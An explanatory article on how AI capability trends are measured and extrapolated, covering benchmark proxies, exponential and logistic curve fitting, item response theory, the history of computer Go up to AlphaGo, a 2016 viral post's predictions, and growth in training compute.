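# Are computers getting exponentially better at understanding the world? How AI capability trends are measured, and when extrapolating them misleads

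## The claim, and how a trend is extrapolated

One way to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) is to extrapolate from capability trends. Researchers record how successive AI systems perform on some measure, plot the results by date, fit a curve to the points and extend it into the future. In 2016, a post widely spread a popular version of this idea, the claim that computers are getting exponentially better at understanding the world.

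That sentence could be about computing power, test scores, economic usefulness or understanding itself, and it fares differently in each case.

Computing power does grow exponentially, meaning that it multiplies by a constant factor in each equal period. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review of forecasting methods (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that the training compute of the most capable models has grown roughly four- to sixfold every year since 2010. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

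Test scores also rise, but they cannot keep up that kind of growth. On MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. The score nearly doubled in three years. Another rise by the same factor would take it to about 170%, which is impossible because the maximum is 100%.

Economic effects can lag behind capabilities. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it affects productivity or employment. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag for AI may be much shorter. Still, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on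 jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Understanding is what the sentence literally claims, and nobody has an agreed way to measure it.

### Why understanding has no unit

Researchers disagree about what understanding is and whether a language model could have any. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) cites a survey that asked 480 natural-language processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those surveyed, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed.

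The disagreement is partly about what "understanding" means. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) imagine a chatbot that excels on every possible benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) but seems to have no subjective experience. Schools of thought differ on whether such a chatbot would understand anything. For anyone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness, no trend in benchmark scores is evidence for or against the claim.

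*Understanding Understanding* (2024) gives a more practical definition. It treats a domain as a set of questions, and understanding the domain as the ability to answer them satisfactorily. This makes understanding testable in principle, but the set is usually so large, often infinite, that an examiner can only sample it. The definition also doesn't specify which questions belong in the set or how much each should count.

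"Better" assumes that understanding comes in degrees. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that some participants in a workshop on GPT-3 took that view, pointing out that children and adults gain mastery gradually. But degrees alone only give an order, and calling the improvement exponential also requires ratios. A ten-year-old understands money better than a five-year-old does, but it is hard to say what it would mean for her to understand it twice as well.

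Every trend that people cite is a trend in a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one of interest. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a proxy captures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. Most AI researchers nonetheless report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

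An example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, shows how a proxy can fail to measure its target. Psychologists use stories, such as one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", to test whether children grasp other people's false beliefs. GPT-3.5 passed many such tests. When an experimenter made the bag transparent, so that the person in the story could see the popcorn, the model often still said the person believed the bag held chocolate. Other researchers found that many of these errors disappeared once the text spelled out what a transparent bag implies, and they blamed gaps in the model's knowledge of the physical world. The two groups drew different conclusions from the same answers about what the model understood.

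*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) is one attempt to supply a unit. It measures the difficulty of a puzzle, such as continuing a sequence, in bits. Each possible description of the hidden pattern gets a score with two parts. The first is how improbable the description is under a reference language model, given the terms already shown, and the second is the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model uses to carry it out. The puzzle's difficulty is the lowest total score. Each extra bit doubles the effort of a systematic search for the answer. Across twelve language models, puzzles that were harder by this measure got fewer correct answers (a rank correlation of −0.79). The scale has a true zero, but it measures only the difficulty of finding patterns, and its values depend on the choice of reference model. Whether progress counts as exponential also depends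 on the unit. A system that gained ten bits a year would be improving linearly in bits but exponentially in the search effort those bits represent.

### Four steps, and what each assumes

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster chooses a measure and assumes that it tracks the capability of interest and will keep doing so. Even a measure that tracks the capability well at first can stop doing so, because developers optimise for the measures they are judged by, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Test questions also leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 could fill in a missing answer option from the MMLU benchmark 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data.

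Next the forecaster collects dated results and assumes they are comparable, though often they are not. Developers report scores obtained with non-standard prompts, and outside evaluators frequently get much lower scores. The version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard had been tuned for conversation and differed substantially from the one it released. The forecaster also has to choose which systems to plot, and a line through the best model at each date can have a different slope from a line through all models.

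The forecaster then fits a curve to the points, assuming that they come from a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve, with errors of some particular kind. Software will find the best-fitting curve of the chosen type, but it will not warn the forecaster if that type is wrong.

The last step is to extend the curve past the final data point, on the assumption that whatever produced the trend will continue. Sarma and colleagues call this assuming continuity, so the method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Sometimes a trend continues because people work to keep it going. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip, started as an observation and became a planning target for the semiconductor industry. Gordon Moore said it had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

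A curve that fits past data well has passed only an in-sample test, because the forecaster used the same data to fit it. An out-of-sample test uses later data. Hindcasting runs such a test without waiting for new data. The forecaster fits only what was known at some past date, then compares the forecast with what followed. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies whose costs tended to fall exponentially. In their model, the logarithm of the cost drifts at a steady average rate, with random shocks. They derived how large the forecast error should be at each time horizon, and the errors of many different technologies fitted the same distribution. This is good evidence that exponential extrapolation can work and can come with realistic error bars. However, the evidence concerns costs, which have a unit, and does not automatically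 carry over to test scores.

### Exponential growth and the logarithmic axis

An exponentially growing quantity follows

y(t) = y₀ · e^(kt) = y₀ · 2^(t/T),

where y₀ is the starting value, k is the growth rate and T is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. The two are linked by T = ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k. If something grows by a factor g each year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln g. Training compute that grows fourfold a year therefore doubles every six months, and at sixfold a year it doubles every four and a half months or so.

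Taking logarithms turns the formula into ln y = ln y₀ + kt, a straight line with slope k. Charts of AI progress therefore often have a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same number. Suppose a chart ten centimetres high shows a quantity that doubles every year for ten years, from 1 to 1,024. On an ordinary axis, the value after five years, 32, is three millimetres above the bottom, and most of the rise comes in the last few years. On a logarithmic axis, the same value is halfway up, and the line rises steadily. Both charts are accurate, but the ordinary axis makes steady exponential growth look like a sudden jump, and the logarithmic axis makes an error of a factor of two look small.

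Growth can also be superexponential, meaning that the doubling time shrinks. On a logarithmic axis the line then bends upwards. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 12 / (1 − 0.9) = 120 months, or ten years. No physical quantity can double infinitely many times, so a model of this kind has to break down before the ten years are up, though it may describe the early years well.

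### The logistic curve and its hidden ceiling

Most things that grow run into a limit. The standard formula for that is the logistic curve, a kind of S-curve, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write as a rule for the speed of growth:

y′(t) = k · (1 − y/L) · y.

L is the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is very close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows to almost nothing. The solution is y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the inflection point, the time when y reaches half of L and is growing fastest.

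An observer can tell an exponential from a logistic curve with the same beginning once the gap between them is large compared with the measurement error. If x is the exponential's value as a fraction of the logistic's ceiling, the logistic's value is x/(1 + x), and the exponential is higher by x times that value. For test scores, a natural measure of error is the sampling error on a test of 100 questions.

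| Logistic | Exponential | Exponential is higher by | Sampling error, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 1% | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5% | 2.2 points |
| 10% | 11.1% | 11% | 3.0 points |
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 4.0 points |
| 50% | 100% | a factor of 2 | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 900% | a factor of 10 | 3.0 points |

At a tenth of the ceiling, the two curves are 1.1 points apart, which is less than the sampling error of 3 points. The gap exceeds the error only at around a fifth of the ceiling.

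The problem is worse in practice, because the forecaster does not know the true growth rate and has to estimate it from the same points. An exponential whose doubling time is 4% too long stays within 3% of the logistic from 1% to 10% of the ceiling, so the forecaster would have little reason to reject it. About three doublings later, when the logistic reaches 50% of the ceiling, the exponential predicts 82%. After another three, it predicts nearly 700%, while the true value is 90%.

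Fitting a logistic from the start does not solve the problem. Sandberg and colleagues sampled a logistic with a ceiling of 1 at five evenly spaced times before the inflection point, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than any of the first three true values, and then estimated the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, but they note that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger. These averages probably make the method look better than it is, because the ceiling was constrained in advance to lie between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

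They also show that even data without noise can fail to reveal the ceiling. The logistic formula assumes that the growth rate falls gradually from the very start, which is why early data contain any information about the ceiling. If the growth rate instead stays constant until half the ceiling is reached, growth up to that point is purely exponential, and even infinitely many perfect measurements of it could not reveal where the ceiling is. Something similar happens when the early cases differ in kind from the later ones. They simulated two epidemics, each in a population made up of a small group and a much larger one. The groups' immunity and incubation periods were quite different in the two epidemics, yet the case counts stayed the same for 18 days before diverging strongly.

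Logistic curves fitted early also tend to err in one direction, putting the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes the same bias, in which fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow. One study published in July 2020 used a logistic model, among other methods, to predict a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. Extending an exponential instead will eventually miss a real ceiling.

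### The same curve against difficulty

AI measurement uses the logistic curve in two ways that are easy to confuse. It describes growth over time, and it also describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. In the second use, the horizontal axis is difficulty, or ability minus difficulty, so the curve doesn't show change over time.

This use comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human exams. The model estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the record of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) sets out for language models, the chance of a correct answer is

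p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

with θ for ability and b for difficulty. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. The formula is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure: ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b. One more unit of ability always adds one to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

A common extension multiplies (θ − b) by a discrimination factor for each question. As *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains, a small increase in ability greatly raises the odds of success on a question with high discrimination, but raises them only gradually on a question with lower discrimination. Two models with the same percentage of correct answers can therefore get different ability estimates if their mistakes fall on questions that discriminate differently. *Position* (2025), a paper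 on the theory behind AI evaluations, treats average accuracy and item response theory as two different ideas of what capability is, and warns that results may be misread if an evaluation doesn't state which one it uses.

A score out of 100% is a poor guide to growth. Suppose a model's ability rises by exactly one unit a year, on a test where every question has the same difficulty. Starting from 50%, the score goes to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain falls from 23 points to 3, even though ability is growing at a constant rate. The scores follow an S-curve over time because they can't exceed 100%. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which stretches the curve out but doesn't remove the ceiling. A plateau near 100% is therefore not evidence of whether the underlying ability is still growing.

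Log-odds remove the ceiling but do not show whether ability grows exponentially. If we write A for e^θ and B for e^b, the Rasch formula becomes p = A/(A + B), which gives exactly the same predictions for every answer on every test. If θ rises in a straight line, A rises exponentially, and no set of right and wrong answers can determine whether θ or A is "really" ability. This is why it matters whether a scale is an interval scale, one on which equal differences in number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Hernández-Orallo also points out that a method that infers difficulty from who solved what cannot be used to predict how hard a question is before anyone has solved it.

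METR, an evaluation organisation, fits a logistic curve to a model's chance of success against the length of a task. The length at which the model succeeds half the time is its time horizon. METR then fits an exponential curve to the growth in time horizons over the years.

### Other ways to forecast AI

Extending a trend is one way to forecast AI progress. Others are asking people for their predictions and modeling the causes of progress. The review by Sarma and colleagues compares these methods, usually for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it mostly means systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Its human authors disclose that language models drafted most of the prose, and say they checked every reference.

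Expert surveys draw on people who know the technology, and repeating them can show how opinion shifts. In 2022 the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. But the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the 2023 survey asked about full automation of labour instead, the median date was 2116. In one analysis of 95 past predictions of AI timelines, experts' forecasts could not be distinguished from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool many people's estimates and react to news faster than surveys do. They have a good record on short-term, well-specified questions, but that record may not carry over to a vaguely defined event years away.

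Causal models are attempts to explain why capability grows. The most influential, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain, then projected when developers could afford it. Her median forecast was about 2050, which she revised two years later to about 2040. Building such a model requires stating assumptions that others can challenge. But estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in such inputs can shift the forecast by decades.

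Trend extrapolation starts from observations and needs no theory of the brain. Sarma and colleagues give trends in compute a high robustness rating, the continuation of the known relationships between compute and model performance a medium one, and specific dates for AGI a low one. They use the ratings to describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not to measure accuracy.

The methods also overlap more than the list suggests. Cotra's model needs a projection of future compute, which is itself an extrapolation, and surveyed experts have presumably seen the same charts as everyone else. Agreement between methods is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. The advantage of extrapolation over the other methods is that it produces numbers for next year as well as for 2040, so others can check fairly soon whether it is failing. No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come true, so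 nobody can check a forecaster's record on that question.

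## The 2016 claim and computer Go

The claim that computers are getting exponentially better at understanding the world comes from Udo Gollub, who runs a company that sells language courses. In 2016 he went to a summit in Berlin organised by Singularity University, a Californian business that teaches executives about fast-changing technology, and posted his notes on Facebook. *A really inspiring post written by Udo Gollub* (Fortuna, 2017) reproduces them in full. The part on AI begins, "Computers become exponentially better in understanding the world." As evidence, Gollub wrote that a computer had beaten the best Go player in the world that year, ten years earlier than expected.

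The notes spread widely, often without Gollub's name. By 20 May 2016 a blogger had pasted them into *Consider this as you amble into the sunset on your Zimmer frame* (2016) as points from the Berlin summit, without naming him. The wording also changed. In a September version, *Into the Future* (Gollub, 2016), computers "will become" exponentially better, which turns a statement about the present into a forecast. Fortuna's copy has separate sentences about young American lawyers being unable to find jobs and IBM's Watson system giving legal advice. The September version combines them, making Watson the reason the lawyers have no work.

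### From Kodak to artificial intelligence

Gollub argued by analogy with Kodak, which in 1998 had 170,000 employees and sold 85% of the world's photo paper, and "within just a few years" was bankrupt. Digital cameras had existed since 1975. The early ones had only 10,000 pixels, but they followed Moore's law, so they disappointed people for a long time and then overtook film quickly. Gollub expected the same to happen to AI, health care, cars, education, 3D printing, farming and jobs.

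The Kodak story is less exact than it sounds, since the company filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, fourteen years after 1998. A bigger weakness is that Gollub extended the pattern from cameras to AI without naming a measure of understanding comparable to a pixel count. His pattern is also very hard to refute. If exponential technologies disappoint for years before they take off, a technology that is still disappointing fits the pattern as well as one that has succeeded, even if it never will.

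Singularity University had a commercial interest in this way of thinking. MIT Technology Review (2017) described it as a for-profit, non-accredited institution dedicated to the theories of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, charging executives $14,000 for a week's course. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, in *Hyping the future* (2018), pointed out that it isn't a university and called it a hybrid of a PR agency for disruptive technology, a seller of short courses and a business incubator. In *On Singularity University and the Danger of Being Exponential* (2018), a blogger who writes as Socrates accused it of a "religious fetish" for words such as "exponential".

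None of this shows that the claim is false. After its opening criticism, the DW article mostly relays the organisation's views, but it does include one measurement. Researchers at MIT estimated that 3D printing improves by 29.4% a year relative to its price. This is an exponential trend in a quantity with a unit, like the falling costs that Farmer and Lafond studied. The article has no such figure for AI.

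### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The idea behind the summit is much older than the post. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technological progress speeds up through positive feedback, because people use the tools from one stage to build the next and because success attracts more money. In his account, each method, which he calls a paradigm, gives exponential growth until it runs out of potential. Then another replaces it and growth continues.

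Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. By his reckoning, this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001, which is faster than exponential growth. He considered Moore's law the fifth paradigm of computing, after mechanical, relay, vacuum-tube and transistor machines. He expected it to end by 2019 at the latest and another paradigm to take over.

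Speed per dollar is a good measure, but Kurzweil also applied the idea to progress in general. He thought the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He seems to have calculated this as 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460, which applies the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years. Nobody can check either number, because there is no unit for measuring a year of progress.

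To predict AI progress from faster computers, a forecaster needs to know how much a program improves when its computer gets faster. Go is a useful example because programmers recorded both the strength of their programs and the speed of their computers.

### Steady progress in rank

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains why the methods that worked for chess failed in Go. A chess player has about 40 possible moves per turn, while a Go player can have more than 250, so searching through the possibilities becomes unmanageable much sooner. Writing a formula for who is ahead is also far harder. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the *New York Times* suggested that Go might take a hundred years or longer (quoted in Wei, *Notch one more for computers*).

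Human Go players start at a rank of around 30 kyu, work down to 1 kyu, and then move up from 1 dan. A difference of one amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places at the start.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected evidence on how fast Go programs had improved. One source was the Ing Challenge, which ran until 2000 and matched the best program against strong teenage players who gave it a handicap. Programs there improved by a bit under one stone a year, but unevenly. The record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and did not change in three others. The program Zen19, which played people on an online server, gained close to one dan a year. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists it at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012.

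On the scale Go players use, the long-run trend in playing strength was roughly a straight line. Computing power grew exponentially over the same period, but playing strength did not simply follow it, for two reasons.

Grace reports that doubling a Go program's computation added about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, and fewer at higher levels. Elo is a log-odds rating scale, like the one in item response theory, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. If processors double in power every two years, hardware alone adds at most about 50 points a year, so exponential growth in computing power produces at best linear growth in rating.

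Go programs gained little from faster processors between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Programmers then switched to Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out random games from each candidate move and counts how often they end in a win. If random play wins 73% of the time after move A and only 54% after move B, A looks better, and the program then explores the promising branches more deeply. Schaeffer and colleagues describe rapid gains after 2005, followed by a few slower years.

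Kurzweil's law is a fair description of this, since a new paradigm arrived as the old one ran out. But a forecaster in 2003 would have needed to know when the next paradigm would arrive, and the law doesn't specify that.

### The forecasts before AlphaGo

In May 2014 a *Wired* reporter asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a machine would beat a top player without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he answered, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. *The Mystery of Go* (2014) reports this exchange and a similar estimate that Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, gave in 2007. Coulom's estimate was far too long. Hsu's, which pointed to 2017, was about right, although he had also dismissed the Monte Carlo methods that brought programs most of the way to beating top players.

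Not everyone agreed with Coulom. Brundage recalls in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing AI, told him about a year before AlphaGo's first victory became public that it would take five years at most. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated from past progress and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was off by one year.

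A rough calculation suggests that this was not luck. The computer-go.info analysis equates a top professional (professional 9 dan) with an amateur 9 dan. On that scale, the leading program was at about 6 kyu at the end of 1997, and Zen19 was at 5 dan by 2012, a gain of ten ranks in about fourteen years. At that pace, programs would gain the four ranks needed to reach 9 dan by late 2017, or by 2016 at Zen19's pace of one rank a year. These dates are approximate because the calculation mixes results from exhibition matches with ratings from an online server, and the top ranks may be closer together than the lower ones. Still, extrapolating the old data linearly was much more accurate than the widely quoted expert guess.

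### What AlphaGo changed

AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in all five formal games of a match in October 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) called beating a professional on the full board "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away", which is probably where Gollub's "10 years earlier than expected" comes from. Scientific American reported that even after that match, Schaeffer and the Go programmer David Fotland expected Lee Sedol, one of the greatest living players, to win the next one. AlphaGo beat him in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, so Gollub was arguably a year early in announcing the defeat of the best player.

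How far Lee's defeat departed from the trend depends on which years the forecaster uses. Extrapolating the long-run trend gives 2016 or 2017. But in 2014 the best programs needed four handicap stones against top professionals, which puts them at about 5.5 dan. Gaining one rank a year from there would have led to a win in late 2017, about twenty months after Lee's defeat. Brundage thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule on reported performance, but he noted that other programs had started to improve again just before it appeared, as their programmers added neural networks.

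Part of the jump came from spending more money. For the match against Fan Hui, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Brundage could find no earlier program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. Most earlier programs were built by one or two people, while DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20. On the smallest hardware tested, 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. More hardware alone raised its Elo rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, which took it from amateur to professional strength. A large company had decided to spend far more than anyone had before, and forecasters cannot predict such a decision by extending a trend in what hobbyists achieve.

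Just before the Lee match, Brundage used the same hardware tests to make his own forecast. He extended the relationship between graphics processors and Elo to the thinking time AlphaGo would have in Seoul, and got a rating of about 3,500, close to Lee's. AlphaGo won, but DeepMind had improved the program since those tests, so the result is not a reliable test of his forecast.

The rest came from better methods. Silver and colleagues had trained one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, which earlier programmers had found hard to do. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, showed that this approach could still improve a great deal. The original AlphaGo had started from 30 million moves by human experts, while Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Goodhill's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* reports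 that after three days of training, and with less computing power, Zero beat the original by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of almost 5,200, compared with about 3,700 for Ke Jie.

That is a lead of 1,500 points. At 100 points per doubling, faster hardware alone would have taken at least fifteen doublings, or thirty years of Moore's law, to produce it. (Ratings that programs earn against each other may exaggerate the gap with humans, but hardly by enough to matter here.) So the old trend roughly predicted when programs would pass the best humans, but not how far ahead they would be within months.

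### Why an early win does not show an exponential

Suppose a program is four ranks below the champion and gains exactly one rank a year. A forecaster who believes it gains half a rank a year will expect it to draw level in eight years, but it will do so in four. The forecaster will be surprised even though the program's progress never accelerated, because the estimated rate was too low.

Showing exponential growth requires a series of measurements, and Gollub had only one win and one missed forecast. The full record does contain a series, from before 1987, when programs already played better than human beginners, to 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the crossing at more than thirty years. Progress looked sudden to people who paid attention only when a champion lost.

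Converting the Elo ratings to odds would make their steady climb look exponential, but as with ability in the Rasch model, this changes only the scale.

The series also tracks only performance at Go, not understanding of the world. Goodhill points out that Go's rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and a program can simulate millions of games exactly. Brundage distinguished between finding general methods for building narrow systems, which researchers had done, and building a general system.

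### Cars, Watson and 2030

Gollub's other predictions about AI came with dates too, or at least some of them did.

He expected self-driving cars to reach the public in 2018 and to start disrupting the car industry around 2020. The first date was nearly right. In December 2018 Waymo, a sister company of Google, began selling rides near Phoenix to a limited group of customers, usually with a safety driver behind the wheel, and in October 2020 it opened fully driverless rides there to the general public. By April 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in a few American cities. Waymo has a working business, but people still buy tens of millions of new cars a year, and Volkswagen, whose engineers Gollub described as terrified of Tesla, still makes millions of them.

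His safety figures show how little measurement the forecast was based on. He assumed that accidents would fall from one per 100,000 km to one per 10 million km, and concluded that this would save a million of the 1.2 million lives lost on the roads each year. Saving that many would require nearly every car to drive itself and to be a hundred times safer, and he cited no trend for either.

Gollub did even worse with Watson. He wrote that it gave basic legal advice with 90% accuracy, against 70% for humans, and that it diagnosed cancer four times more accurately than nurses. The May 2016 copy has doctors in place of nurses, and neither version names a test. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson project before shelving it, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business. Gollub also told law students to stop immediately, because there would be 90%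 fewer lawyers. He gave no date, but the American Bar Association counted about 1.3 million lawyers in the United States in both 2016 and 2024. Language models, which derive very little from Watson, can now do some of the legal work he had in mind. He was therefore partly right that computers would take on this work, but wrong about which system would do it and how soon.

He also predicted that by 2020 apps would be able to tell from people's faces whether they were lying. No one has convincingly shown that an app can do this.

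The prediction that computers will be more intelligent than humans in 2030 is still open. Kurzweil had long given 2029 as the date for human-level AI, so Gollub's date is probably not an independent estimate. Gollub didn't say how to compare computers with humans. The prediction came true in 2017 if being better at Go is enough, but it could fail if computers have to match people at everything they do, including physical work.

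## Training compute and language-model loss

Gollub had no series of measurements to support his claim about AI. Two years later, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) provided one for computing power. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is growth of about 11.5-fold (2^(12/3.4)) a year. Compute had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, and AlphaGo Zero. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown about sevenfold.

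As with Go, a forecaster also needs to know how performance changes with compute. The best-tested trend of this kind links compute to loss, a language model's average error in predicting the next token. This trend has held up much better than OpenAI's trend in training compute, which stopped holding almost as soon as OpenAI published it. But the loss trend doesn't reliably predict particular abilities.

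### How OpenAI counted operations

When a paper described its network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples the network processed. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and a guess at the fraction of that speed they achieved, usually 33%. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics cards for five to six days, the first method gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the second gave 0.0058. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or just under 10²⁰ operations.) OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a quantity that grew 300,000-fold.

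The post attributed the growth partly to better chips, but mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors, and large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. OpenAI expected cost to limit the growth eventually. But the largest runs still used hardware worth only a few million dollars, and OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

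### Where the line went

In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated that OpenAI's line had reached 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out in May 2020. GPT-3 had needed about 3,600. The table extends the line from there and compares it with estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a database of AI models. The fourth column starts from GPT-3's compute and grows fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI found in 2022 for notable models since 2010. Grok is the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The table's figures are in FLOP (floating-point operations), the usual unit of training compute.

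| Model | Released | Doubling every 3.4 months | Fourfold a year from GPT-3 | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | starting point | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

By Grok 4, OpenAI's line is too high by a factor of about 900, while the fourfold rate is still within a factor of two. Epoch found that rate before GPT-4 and the two Groks came out, so this is a reasonable out-of-sample test. Starting from a model other than GPT-3 would, however, shift the whole column.

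With the newer data included, growth looks slightly faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts it at fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months. Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months instead of 5.2 would mean about six more doublings, or nearly 70 times as much compute.

Growth in training compute soon fell behind the trend in OpenAI's chart. A forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, compared the chart with the largest experiments of 2018 to 2021 and found that compute had doubled less than once in three years, while the trend implied about ten doublings.

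Epoch's database suggests that the slowdown began before OpenAI published. It lists Google's translation system of September 2016 at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which implies a doubling every 3.5 months since AlexNet, in agreement with OpenAI. But the compute used by the largest run in the database then grew by only about a third until the second half of 2019. OpenAI's chart shows no such pause because it puts AlphaGo Zero much higher. Its factor of 300,000 over AlexNet implies about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, over 200 times the 6.5 × 10²⁰ that Epoch now lists. The two organisations may not be counting the same thing. If Epoch's figure is the comparable one, the post's well-known factor of 300,000 depends on a single bad data point. This would not affect the evidence for rapid growth up to 2016.

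### Why cost bent the line

The yearly growth factor for the cost of a training run is the growth factor for compute divided by the growth factor for compute per dollar. Compute per dollar improves far more slowly than 11.5-fold a year, so almost all of OpenAI's trend had to come from bigger budgets. Budgets were easy to increase at first because the trend started with a training run that used only two graphics cards.

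Lohn and Musser used Google's cloud rates to estimate what the trend would cost. A training run on the trend line would have cost $9.4 million when GPT-3 came out and more than $450 million by the end of 2021. In May 2023, the cost would have passed the $13 billion spent on the search for the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would have passed the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still grow about eightfold a year and would pass US GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later.

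The supply of chips implied a similar limit. By December 2025, one training run would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser acknowledged that their chip count was rough, but the projected growth was so fast that a tenfold error, or 3.3 doublings, would have moved the date by only a year.

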